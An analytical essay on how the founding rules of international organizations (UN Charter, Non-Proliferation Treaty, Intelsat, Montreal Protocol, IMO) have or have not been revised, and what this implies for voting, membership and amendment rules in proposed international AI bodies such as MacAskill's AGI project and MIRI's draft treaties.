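States have only partly kept the commitments they made when they extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. China tested a weapon four days after the extension, and France resumed testing that September. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. States have not agreed on a treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, or on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

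By giving up a second vote in 2020, the non-nuclear states probably lost real but modest leverage, and they received mostly promises in return. Their threat to let the treaty end was never very credible, because most of them would have lost their protection against a nuclear-armed neighbour. In 2000, without any such threat, they got the nuclear-weapon states to give an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. But a failed review conference has little effect on the five nuclear-weapon states, whereas a vote on extension would at least have forced them to seek the other states' support.

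### Intelsat's interim agreements

A provisional agreement is a founding agreement that its parties intend to replace with a definitive one. The best-known case is Intelsat, the organization that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, describes Intelsat's early history in detail and proposes copying Intelsat for AI.

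In 1961 the US government committed itself to a global satellite system. The US was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, and it wanted to reach developing countries before anyone else did. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would mainly connect rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the system with foreign partners.

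The United States kept the negotiations away from the UN, where the Soviet Union might have delayed them and developing countries would have wanted one vote per state. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realized that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the talks began.

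Votes were based on each member's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States inflated its share by counting long-distance calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because new members could receive up to 17% of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, and that would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%. Other histories give an initial share of 61%, which would fall to 50.6%.

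On that basis the United States began with 61 votes out of 100, Western Europe with 30.5, and Canada, Japan and Australia with 8.5 between them. No decision could pass without the United States. But on fourteen important subjects it also needed 12.5 votes from other members, so the support of Canada, Japan and Australia was not enough and it had to find at least four votes in Europe. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes for some of these subjects, including the budget, contracts and launches. On those subjects the Europeans could delay a decision but, at least with the original shares, could not stop one that Canada, Japan and Australia all supported along with the United States. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

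COMSAT also managed the system, so the company with most of the votes was running the organization from day to day.

### How the members replaced them

The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene negotiations on definitive ones. They also required the new agreements to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the money that members had already invested, and give all parties a part in making policy.

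Intelsat's governing committee reported on the alternatives in December 1968, and the first conference met in Washington the following February. The negotiations took three conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a compromise that the working group turned into a draft. The members agreed on the text in May 1971, opened it for signature in August and brought it into force in February 1973.

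| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61% at first, never below half | At most 40%, whatever its use of the system |
| Passing an important decision | The United States plus 12.5% (sometimes 8.5%) | Two thirds of the votes and at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition until 1979 |
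| Body with one vote per country | None | Assembly of Parties |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The alternative majority in the new board greatly weakened the United States' power to block decisions. Suppose the board had 25 governors and the United States cast 40% of the votes. The others would have 60%, short of the two thirds needed to pass a decision by weighted votes. But the decision would still pass if 22 of the other 24 governors were in favour. The United States could still stop most decisions, but it would now need three allies to do so.

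### Why the United States accepted less control

Forethought's explanation is that the United States got early control in exchange for a promise about the future. The most important decisions came first, above all the choice of satellite. American officials wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and so work with simpler ground stations that poor countries could afford. By 1969 the system covered the world and the Americans had most of what they wanted from it, so later influence was worth less to them.

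Both sides also expected American technological dominance to fade. The Europeans therefore wanted to postpone the definitive terms until their own position was stronger, and the Americans wanted to keep the interim terms as long as possible.

European capacity grew more slowly than expected. The joint European rocket failed repeatedly and governments abandoned it in the early 1970s, so when the definitive agreements were signed, the United States was the only Western country that could launch a satellite of this kind. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed tiny. If the bargaining had depended only on who could build an alternative, the Americans would have had little reason to give up their veto.

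Making the agreements provisional cannot have been enough either. The interim agreements stayed in force until the members replaced them, which favoured the United States. The definitive agreements also needed approval from members with two thirds of the investment, and the United States held more than half. It could have let the talks drag on for years.

By 1971 the membership had grown from eleven signatories to about eighty. A worldwide system is worth little without foreign ground stations and foreign callers, and its political purpose was to win friends. If the United States had broken its written promise to renegotiate, it would have damaged the system it had set out to build. The provisional form seems to have put the voting rule on the agenda at a fixed time and made refusal look like bad faith. It worked because the United States still needed the other members' cooperation, though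 not their rockets. If the founders had written the 50.6% floor into a permanent treaty, the other members would have had the same leverage but no agreed time to use it.

By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) stayed provisional for 47 years. Governments began applying it in 1948 while they waited for an International Trade Organization that was to absorb it, but the US Congress never approved the new organization and nobody had a duty to negotiate a substitute. The promise that the Pan American Sanitary Bureau would "in due course" join the World Health Organization was not fulfilled either.

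### Easier amendment for technical rules

Some treaties let members change technical rules faster than the rest of the text. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can be changed by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes how fast countries must phase out a chemical the protocol already covers. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, without ratification or a right to opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

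The parties used adjustments to tighten the rules quickly. In 1987 industrialized countries agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The parties introduced the requirement for two majorities in 1990, when they were trying to bring in China and India. Under the original protocol, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of these chemicals, so the biggest consumers could together block a decision. Changing this rule required the slow procedure, with ratification. The change succeeded because the industrialized countries needed China and India to join.

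The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, treats silence as acceptance for most changes to its technical safety rules. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A state that objects in time does not have to follow the amendment.

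With 150 parties, the old rule required 100 governments to accept an amendment before it took effect, whereas under tacit acceptance it takes effect unless 51 object. Governments that are slow to respond now count in favour, and the IMO has amended the convention regularly since. The tonnage test still protects the large ship registries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register over two fifths of the world's tonnage, so they need few allies to block an amendment.

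Neither procedure applies to votes or seats. In December 2021 the IMO's members agreed to enlarge its Council from 40 seats to 52. That amendment to the founding treaty needs express acceptance by two thirds of the members, and in the mid-2020s it still lacked enough acceptances.

### The defaults compared

Founders can also let a single privilege expire while the rest of the treaty continues, as the European Union did with an old voting rule. From 2004 Poland had 27 votes in the Council of Ministers and Germany had 29, though Germany had more than twice as many people. The Lisbon Treaty replaced these weights with a rule requiring majorities of both states and population. After Poland objected, it got a transition period during which any government could demand a vote under the old rule. That right ended on 31 March 2017. To keep it, Poland would have needed a treaty change ratified by every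 other member, so the difficulty of amendment, which normally protects a privilege, made this one hard to extend.

| Device | Trigger | Who decides | Default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 109(3) | The Assembly's tenth session, 1955 | A majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members call the conference, but all five permanent members must ratify its results | The Charter stays as it is | Members voted for a conference and never set a date |
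| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X(2) | 25 years in force | A majority of the parties | Unclear | Indefinite extension in 1995 |
| Intelsat's interim agreements | A report on alternatives, then talks that the United States had to convene | The members, with American consent | The interim agreements continue | New agreements in 1973 that ended the American veto |
| GATT's provisional application | None | The governments that had agreed to it | The provisional agreement continues | Replacement after 47 years |
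| Montreal Protocol adjustments | A proposal from any party | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities in both groups | The old schedule continues | Repeated tightening |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Adoption of a technical amendment | Parties that object | The amendment takes effect | Regular changes |
| The EU's old voting weights | A fixed date, 31 March 2017 | Nobody | The privilege ends | It ended on time |

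When the old rule stayed in force unless members agreed to change it, a scheduled review changed it only if the rule's beneficiaries wanted something from the other members. This was true of Intelsat but not of the UN Charter. The IMF's five-year quota reviews have the same weakness as Article 109(3), because members can complete one on time and redistribute nothing. The two devices that made change the default worked more reliably, but founders have used them for technical rules and for a temporary concession. In the cases covered here, no great powers agreed at the outset that their main privilege would lapse unless the other members renewed it.

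### How often to renegotiate

Barbara Koremenos, one of the political scientists behind the rational design account, argues in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states hesitate to commit themselves when they cannot tell how an agreement will distribute its benefits. A fixed term lets them try the agreement, learn how it works and then renegotiate. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On her reading, most parties had seen by 1995 that the treaty suited them, and they no longer needed an end date.

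Renegotiation is burdensome, so shorter terms are not always better. Suppose a rule fits perfectly in its first year, but as conditions change, the members lose 1 unit of benefit in its second year, 2 in its third, and so on. Each renegotiation makes the rule fit again, but the members lose 15 units in the process.

| Years between renegotiations | Average cost of an outdated rule per year | Cost of renegotiating per year | Total |
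|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 12.6 |

The best interval between renegotiations is five or six years. If conditions change twice as fast, it falls to four years, and if renegotiation costs four times as much, it rises to eleven.

Koremenos later tested the idea on a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, security, the environment and human rights. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that fixed terms were common, and more likely where the parties faced greater uncertainty. This is good evidence that governments do plan for revision.

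It is weaker evidence about founding rules. Many agreements in the sample have only two parties, and either can refuse a bad renewal. Founding treaties of large organizations rarely have an end date, though the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty ran for 50 years and expired in 2002. The data also record which clauses states wrote, not whether the clauses later shifted power from one member to another. Finally, the arithmetic above assumes that an outdated rule harms everyone, but the members it favours may gain from it. Those members will prefer a longer interval than the others, or no fixed interval at all.

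### What openness to revision costs

Repeated bargaining takes time and attention. The Intelsat talks lasted more than two years, and a small foreign ministry preparing for a conference every five years may do little else in that field. Members can also use a review to reopen points they lost before. These problems are smaller when a review covers a narrow question, such as the phase-out date for one chemical, than when the entire text is open.

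Uncertainty about future rules can discourage members from committing themselves. In 1995, supporters of extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely argued that if it might end in 25 years, states would keep their nuclear options open. Companies and governments that invest in satellites or power stations have a similar worry. Intelsat's interim agreements guaranteed that investments would be safe whatever the new voting rule was, and the members still changed who was in charge.

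The risk that revision will weaken the rules is harder to contain. A conference to review the UN Charter would open the ban on using force and the references to human rights to renegotiation, as well as the veto, and several governments would like fewer obligations under the first two. The high threshold for ratification protects those provisions just as it protects the permanent members. The Montreal Protocol's fast procedure could in principle slow down a phase-out as well as speed it up. The parties have used it mostly to tighten the rules, but while substitutes were getting cheaper and the evidence of damage was getting stronger. Where those conditions are reversed and compliance becomes more expensive with time, an easy amendment procedure would help states that want to relax the rules.

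## The argument for a revisable AI body, premise by premise

People who design an international AI body could draw a simple lesson from the United Nations and the IMF, which is to write founding rules that members can change. The lesson holds only if five claims are true:

1. States may found an AI body quickly, from whatever drafts are at hand.
2. Founding rules on votes, classes of member and amendment tend to persist.
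3. AI, and the distribution of AI capability, will change faster than such rules.
4. The mismatch would be costly.
5. Founders can make the rules easier to revise at an acceptable price.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, come close to making this argument. They use the history of trade, environmental and labour organizations to warn that a badly designed central body for AI could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", meaning worse than leaving AI to many separate organizations. They say little about voting shares or classes of member, so applying their warning to those rules is an inference from older organizations. Nobody can test it yet because no international AI body with binding powers exists.

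### Would the founders be in a hurry?

Wasil (2024) says in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that as leaders pay more attention to AI's risks, there may be a window in which the major powers seriously consider an agreement. Negotiators who expect a window to close have little time to compare designs, so they will probably start from an existing text. In San Francisco, for example, delegates finished the UN Charter in two months by working from the Dumbarton Oaks proposals.

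Founding usually takes much longer. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited another eight for it to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues, who cite this example, expect talks on AI to be slow too, because a few states have far more at stake than the others and companies know more than governments. Wasil adds that the use of atomic bombs in the Second World War had made the danger obvious before states founded the IAEA. Experts still disagree, however, about when and how AI might threaten international security.

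How quickly countries reach an agreement also depends on how many are negotiating. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. An AI body founded quickly would therefore probably have few founders, and they would write the rules for everyone who joined later.

The argument requires only that founders have to fix rules before they know how AI will develop, which is hard to dispute. A slow founding would not solve this problem. An AI treaty that took as long as the Kyoto Protocol would enter into force eleven years after the talks began, and its text would describe AI as it had been eight years earlier.

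### Which rules would last

A founding rule is likely to last if it gives a privilege to a state whose consent is needed to remove it. The record supports this better than the claim that founding rules in general tend to persist, which is too broad because nobody knows how often attempts to change them succeed.

The narrower claim is enough for the argument if an AI body would have such rules, and it probably would. The United States and China would each have reason to demand some protection against being outvoted, and neither would want other members to be able to remove it.

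Early choices can also spread beyond the organization that made them. Cihon and colleagues trace the practice of setting targets and timetables from an air pollution convention to the Montreal Protocol, then to the Kyoto Protocol and countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. The rules of a first AI body could similarly shape any body that replaced it.

### How fast does AI leadership change?

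The research organization Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score. It calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about nine points higher than its GPT-5, released in August 2025.

The leading AI model changes often. In a 2026 data insight on GPT-4's long lead, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

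Epoch AI's tally of lead changes overstates how often one company overtakes another. It counts any higher score, even one within the margin of error, and several of the changes were between OpenAI's own models, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each been in first place. A rule that named the leading company and gave it a privilege would have gone out of date within weeks.

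But all the record-holders are American companies, and international organizations give votes to states. In data from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model was between 4 and 14 months behind the best American one, and 7 months behind on average. More recent scores show a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier.

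There is some evidence that China is catching up. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyberattack tasks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

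A newer Chinese model makes steady catching up look less certain. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

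The two countries look almost equal by another measure. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the performance gap between top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of several months, because even a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

On this evidence, the order of the two leading states has not changed since 2023. If founders had given the United States the most votes and China the second most that year, the ranking would still fit. The IMF is another reason for caution. In the 1980s, four decades after its founding, the advanced economies' votes still roughly matched their share of world output.

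The best reply is that three years is short compared with the life of a founding rule, and a lead of a few months is small enough that a country could lose it through one failed generation of models or a shortage of chips. The ranking could therefore change while the original voting rule was still in force, but this is a prediction rather than a finding from the data.

Technical thresholds are a clearer case of rapid change. Suppose founders had decided in 2025 to inspect every model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, so the rule would have covered it. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out less than nine months later and scored almost the same, but it took about 0.97 × 10²⁵, so the rule would have missed it. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and two models with similar scores may not be equally dangerous. But a fixed threshold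 can miss capable models as training becomes more efficient.

### How much harm would outdated rules do?

The Montreal Protocol has already had a problem of this kind. Countries replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues recount that the protocol encouraged this from 1987. The parties addressed the problem only almost three decades later, through the Kigali Amendment. The fast adjustment procedure did not apply because hydrofluorocarbons were not on the protocol's list, and political disagreement also contributed to the delay.

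Export controls are a closer parallel to AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. They decide by consensus, so one member can block updates to the control lists, and Russia has been accused of doing so. Newer technology may then be exported without controls.

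Even a fairly quick amendment could be too slow for an AI body. The UN's 1963 amendments took 20 months to come into force, about three to five times the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models. By the time states had ratified a new rule about a dangerous ability, open-weight models might have had that ability for a year or more, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

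Outdated voting shares seem less urgent. The IMF has continued to lend although China has far fewer votes than its economy would justify, and most of the harm has been to the under-represented countries. An AI body might be more vulnerable to outdated shares, because it would depend on the leading AI states to admit inspectors. If one of those states left, inspectors would lose access to its laboratories, whereas a country that needs a loan hurts itself by leaving the IMF.

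However, a state whose departure would do that much damage has a strong bargaining position and may get more votes. Lipscy's argument about outside options implies this, although China has gained no votes at the World Bank since 2018 despite having rival banks to turn to. The claim that a mismatch would be harmful is therefore strong for technical rules and plausible, but unproven, for votes.

### The Collingridge dilemma

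Founders often can't avoid bad rules by waiting until they know more. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but people know too little about its effects to say what they should change. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time people know the effects, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive.

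An AI body would face this dilemma with both the technology and its own rules. At its founding, nobody would know which states would lead in AI or what the most dangerous systems would be able to do. A decade later, members would know much more, but some would have gained votes, budgets and posts they wanted to keep. The WHO's regional offices became hard to reform in this way.

The dilemma does not always hold. Industry had used ozone-destroying chemicals for decades before governments agreed to phase them out, yet the phase-out succeeded because substitutes became available. The dilemma also leaves room for founders to act early, and Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Whether founders can follow this advice depends on what they would have to give up.

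### The price of easier revision

Tools for keeping an organization's rules revisable already exist. Cihon and colleagues list periodic renegotiation, adding to a treaty in modules, regulating by broad principles, and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless members renew it. Another tool is the interim agreement, which Intelsat's members used. But critics of easy revision have reasonable objections.

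**Powerful states may join only if their privileges are secure.** Truman believed that the Senate would have rejected the UN Charter without the veto. Such states can also get weaker obligations in return for joining. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators gave the Paris Agreement few binding obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway.

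Founders could offer a leading state special protection for a fixed period. This worked with Intelsat, where the United States expected its lead to fade and needed foreign partners. A government that expects a large and lasting advantage from AI has less reason to accept such an offer. It might still accept a permanent veto over the use of force against it, combined with a temporary advantage in ordinary votes. Evatt drew a similar distinction between sanctions and peaceful settlement.

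This reply only partly answers the objection. If a leading state insists on a permanent privilege and the body cannot work without that state, the founders may have to choose between a body that is hard to change and no body at all.

**Members could weaken safeguards if the rules were easy to revise.** A limit on AI training becomes more expensive to obey as the systems it prohibits become more profitable. Governments may then want to relax the limit when it matters most.

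One solution is to make safeguards easier to tighten than to relax. Suppose members have 100 votes in total, and tightening a limit takes 60 while relaxing it takes 80. A group with 25 votes can then stop the others from relaxing the limit but not from tightening it.

Many proposals would loosen some rules and tighten others. Members might want to exempt medical models from inspection while adding new checks on models that can write malware. Somebody would have to decide which majority applied, as in the Security Council's old disputes over which questions were procedural. Requiring a larger majority to loosen rules than to tighten them would also make overly strict rules hard to correct, and some states might stay out because they could not tell how strict the others would later make them.

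**States may not trust the promises of a body that its members can easily revise.** Suppose a state gives up a military AI project in return for access to other countries' AI systems. If a majority can cancel that access next year, the state would be foolish to give up the project first. This illustrates Pierson's point that rigid rules make some cooperation possible.

Founders could make the main promises hard to change and leave procedures and technical rules open to revision, much as Intelsat's interim agreements protected investments but left the voting rule to be decided later. However, changes to voting power could still put a promise at risk. If 80% of weighted votes can cancel a promise, members could redistribute the votes until its opponents had 80%. Requiring the consent of the states that had relied on the promise would protect it better.

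A rigid text does not by itself make promises credible. Wasil points out that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, two years after it took effect. No amendment rule can prevent a government from leaving. States would believe an AI agreement mainly because inspectors could check compliance and members would lose something by leaving. Both can be true of an agreement that members revise regularly.

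The risk that easy revision will keep states out therefore depends greatly on which rules it covers. Founders can probably make technical rules easy to revise, since few states would stay out over a procedure for updating a list. It is much less clear that the leading AI states would join if their main privileges were easy to revise, and the historical record contains few cases in which leading states accepted such terms.

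### A body that states ignore or replace

Rigid founding rules are a problem only if the body has influence. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States blocked it at the G7 the next year, and the talks moved to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Cihon and colleagues observe that governments and companies can choose among forums in this way. They also note that leading AI companies took part in the OECD's expert group but seemed less interested in UN forums.

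States can also join a body and then prevent it from enforcing its rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors much as the IAEA does, found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended some of its rights. Tougher measures would have needed action by the Security Council. Wasil writes that opposition there blocked them and that Russia supported Syria. The OPCW's own voting rules did not affect that outcome.

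This objection changes the priorities more than the conclusion. Founders should not lose a leading state or weaken inspections to get a better amendment rule. But a review clause takes little time to draft, and it might keep some states from leaving over outdated voting rules. It would do nothing about a government that opposes limits on AI altogether.

A central body could also do worse than become irrelevant early. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective body that survives may block better efforts. An end date would then be more useful than an easy amendment rule, because the body would close without requiring any agreement from states that had lost interest.

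### Which rules should be hard to change?

These objections apply to some rules much more than others, so founders do not have to make every rule in the treaty equally hard to change. For each rule, the two risks that matter are that it will stay in force after it goes out of date and that members will damage it while it is still useful.

A made-up example shows how the balance can differ. Suppose a technical threshold has a 90% chance of going out of date within five years. An easy procedure would fix it in half of those cases, and each fix would prevent 10 units of harm, so the expected benefit is 4.5 units. There is a 10% chance that the threshold stays good, and in that case a 20% chance that members spoil it, which would do 10 units of harm. The expected loss is therefore only 0.2 units, so the easy procedure is clearly better.

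Suppose a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons has only a 10% chance of going out of date. With the same chance of a fix and the same saving, the expected benefit of easy revision is 0.5. But if members wrongly dropped the ban, the harm might be 50 units. With the same 20% chance of this happening while the ban is still useful, the expected loss is 9. The ban should therefore be hard to change, because the expected loss from easy revision is larger than the expected benefit.

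Nobody has measured these risks for real rules. The following table is an inference from the older organizations and the evidence on AI:

| Kind of rule | How soon it may go out of date | Main danger of easy revision | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Decades | A majority turns the body to other ends | A large majority and ratification |
| Prohibitions | Years to decades | Members drop a safeguard that has become expensive | Harder to relax than to tighten |
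| Vote shares | Years to decades | Constant fights over power | A fixed date on which the old shares expire |
| Classes of member | Years | States enter a higher class by breaking the rules | Published criteria and regular reassessment |
| Technical thresholds | Months | Governments exempt their own companies | Changes that take effect unless enough members object |

Vote shares are the hardest to place. If they expire on a set date, the states they favour cannot keep them just by waiting, but members need to know what replaces the old shares if they cannot agree on new ones. Founders could specify a formula in advance, though they would have to decide how to measure AI capability. The gap between the same two countries looks different when measured in months of lag, as a percentage or by cyberattack tests, and Epoch AI sometimes revises old scores when it adds new tests.

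A formula based on capability would also reward states for building more powerful systems, which is a strange incentive for a body meant to reduce the dangers of an AI race. Votes could instead depend partly on financial contributions or on how much computing capacity a state opens to inspection, so that a state could gain influence by helping the body do its work.

Rules that divide members into classes raise the same problem. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the other 22 are elected. A newcomer can qualify for one of the 13 seats without an amendment because the criterion is capability, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date. In an AI body, it would be safer to give members of an open class seats and extra duties than permission to do what other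 members may not. Such permission would reward states for breaking the rules to qualify, as an open class of nuclear-weapon states would have done.

The amendment rule has to be at least as hard to change as the most protected rule in the treaty. Suppose members need 80% of the votes to drop a prohibition but only 60% to change the amendment rule. A group with 60% of the votes could lower the requirement for dropping prohibitions to 60% and then drop the one it disliked.

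## Voting, membership and revision in draft designs for an AI body

Researchers have written three draft treaties for an AI body in enough detail to work out who could change them. In one, the United States could block any amendment. In another, either the United States or China could, and in the third, any single member could. Since 2025, governments have also founded a few smaller bodies, which already involve choices about membership and control.

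### MacAskill's project to build AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill describes the first design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Member states would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. MacAskill bases the design on Intelsat. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but he wants to give critics something concrete.

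The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with each other. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be included because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan would not be a founder, since MacAskill wants China to be able to join later.

Members vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their share of the project:

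| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population | 10% | Unclear for countries outside the project |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

Most decisions need a majority of the votes, which the United States would hold, so it could make them alone. Major decisions, which include when to deploy a model, whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and whether to amend the treaty, need two thirds of the votes.

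With 52% of the votes, the United States could therefore block a later reduction of its share, because the other members would have at most 48% and would need almost 67%. It would keep this veto until its share fell by nearly 19 percentage points. Issuing new equity could dilute its share without an amendment, but MacAskill does not list this as a major decision, so the American majority would probably control it too.

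Under the draft treaty, the United States might at first be able to amend the text alone. Before any later sales, countries hold 77 percentage points of equity. If all of it carries votes, the United States has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. If countries outside the project cannot vote, it has 52 out of 67, or 77.6%. Other countries would have to buy more than 1 percentage point in the first case, or more than 11 in the second, to end this power. Sales to companies would not change this, because companies cannot vote.

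In his summary of the plan, MacAskill avoids the problem by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree. The treaty text omits this condition, apparently by mistake, since he wants the most important decisions to involve "meaningful constraints on US power". But if governments adopted the text as it stands, the mistake would become part of the founding rules, and the United States could block its correction.

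MacAskill assumes that the United States would not join with less than a majority of the votes. ITER, a joint project to develop fusion power, is a partial counterexample. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relied partly on conversations with language models, the European Union has about 45% of the votes in ITER and no other member has more than about 10%. Amendments need unanimity. The United States and China accepted these terms, but fusion power was decades away and the EU was paying the largest share. AGI would matter far more to American security, so MacAskill's assumption is probably sound, at least while the United States leads in AI.

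### How the project could be revised

MacAskill lists his aims in rough order of importance, and the last is to avoid locking in major decisions. He pursues it mainly by making the treaty interim. Members would agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. They could also adjust the limit on training outside the project, initially 10²⁷ computing operations.

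The draft does not settle who has to approve the definitive arrangements, or which terms apply if there is no agreement on them. If the interim terms continue, as Intelsat's did, and the United States likes them, it can keep them just by waiting. The United States needed foreign partners for Intelsat, but it might need them much less five years after AGI.

The starting point of the five years could also cause trouble. An expert committee would, if necessary, decide when AGI has arrived, but MacAskill does not explain who would appoint it. If the appointment is an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the experts who determine when the five years begin, and therefore when its own terms end. The 2045 deadline limits the delay, but it is nearly two decades away.

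The physical arrangements may protect the other founders better than the review date. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock a model. These arrangements would give the other founders something to withhold in a renegotiation. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches. Without some arrangement of this kind, the promise to renegotiate is weak.

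The list of founding members is also closed. China could buy equity and vote, but it would need an amendment to become a founder or hold part of an encrypted model. So would a country that became essential to chip production in the 2030s. The list would last as long as the interim treaty, even if the supply chain that justified it changed.

### Two treaties to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, which it believes would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

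The agreement revises *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two texts have much the same technical rules but distribute power very differently.

| Action | Website treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to the training limit | The director-general, for 30 days | The same |
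| Lasting change to the limit | A majority of the 15-member Executive Council | The technical body, unless the United States or China objects |
| Amendment | No party objects | The United States and China agree |
| Change to the Council's permanent membership | An amendment | The United States and China agree |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

*Article III*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the permanent members of the UN Security Council five of the 15 Executive Council seats. All parties elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote and no veto, so eight states could change the training limit even if all five permanent members opposed the change. If only the minimum of ten members attended, six votes would be enough.

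This makes technical rules easy to update, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China joining on these terms. A majority of elected members could tighten the limit on the two countries' AI industries, or relax it when the two countries thought that dangerous. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, the Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China, decides by consensus, and lets either member veto what the technical body does. This fits a pattern in Forethought's overview that smaller organizations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity.

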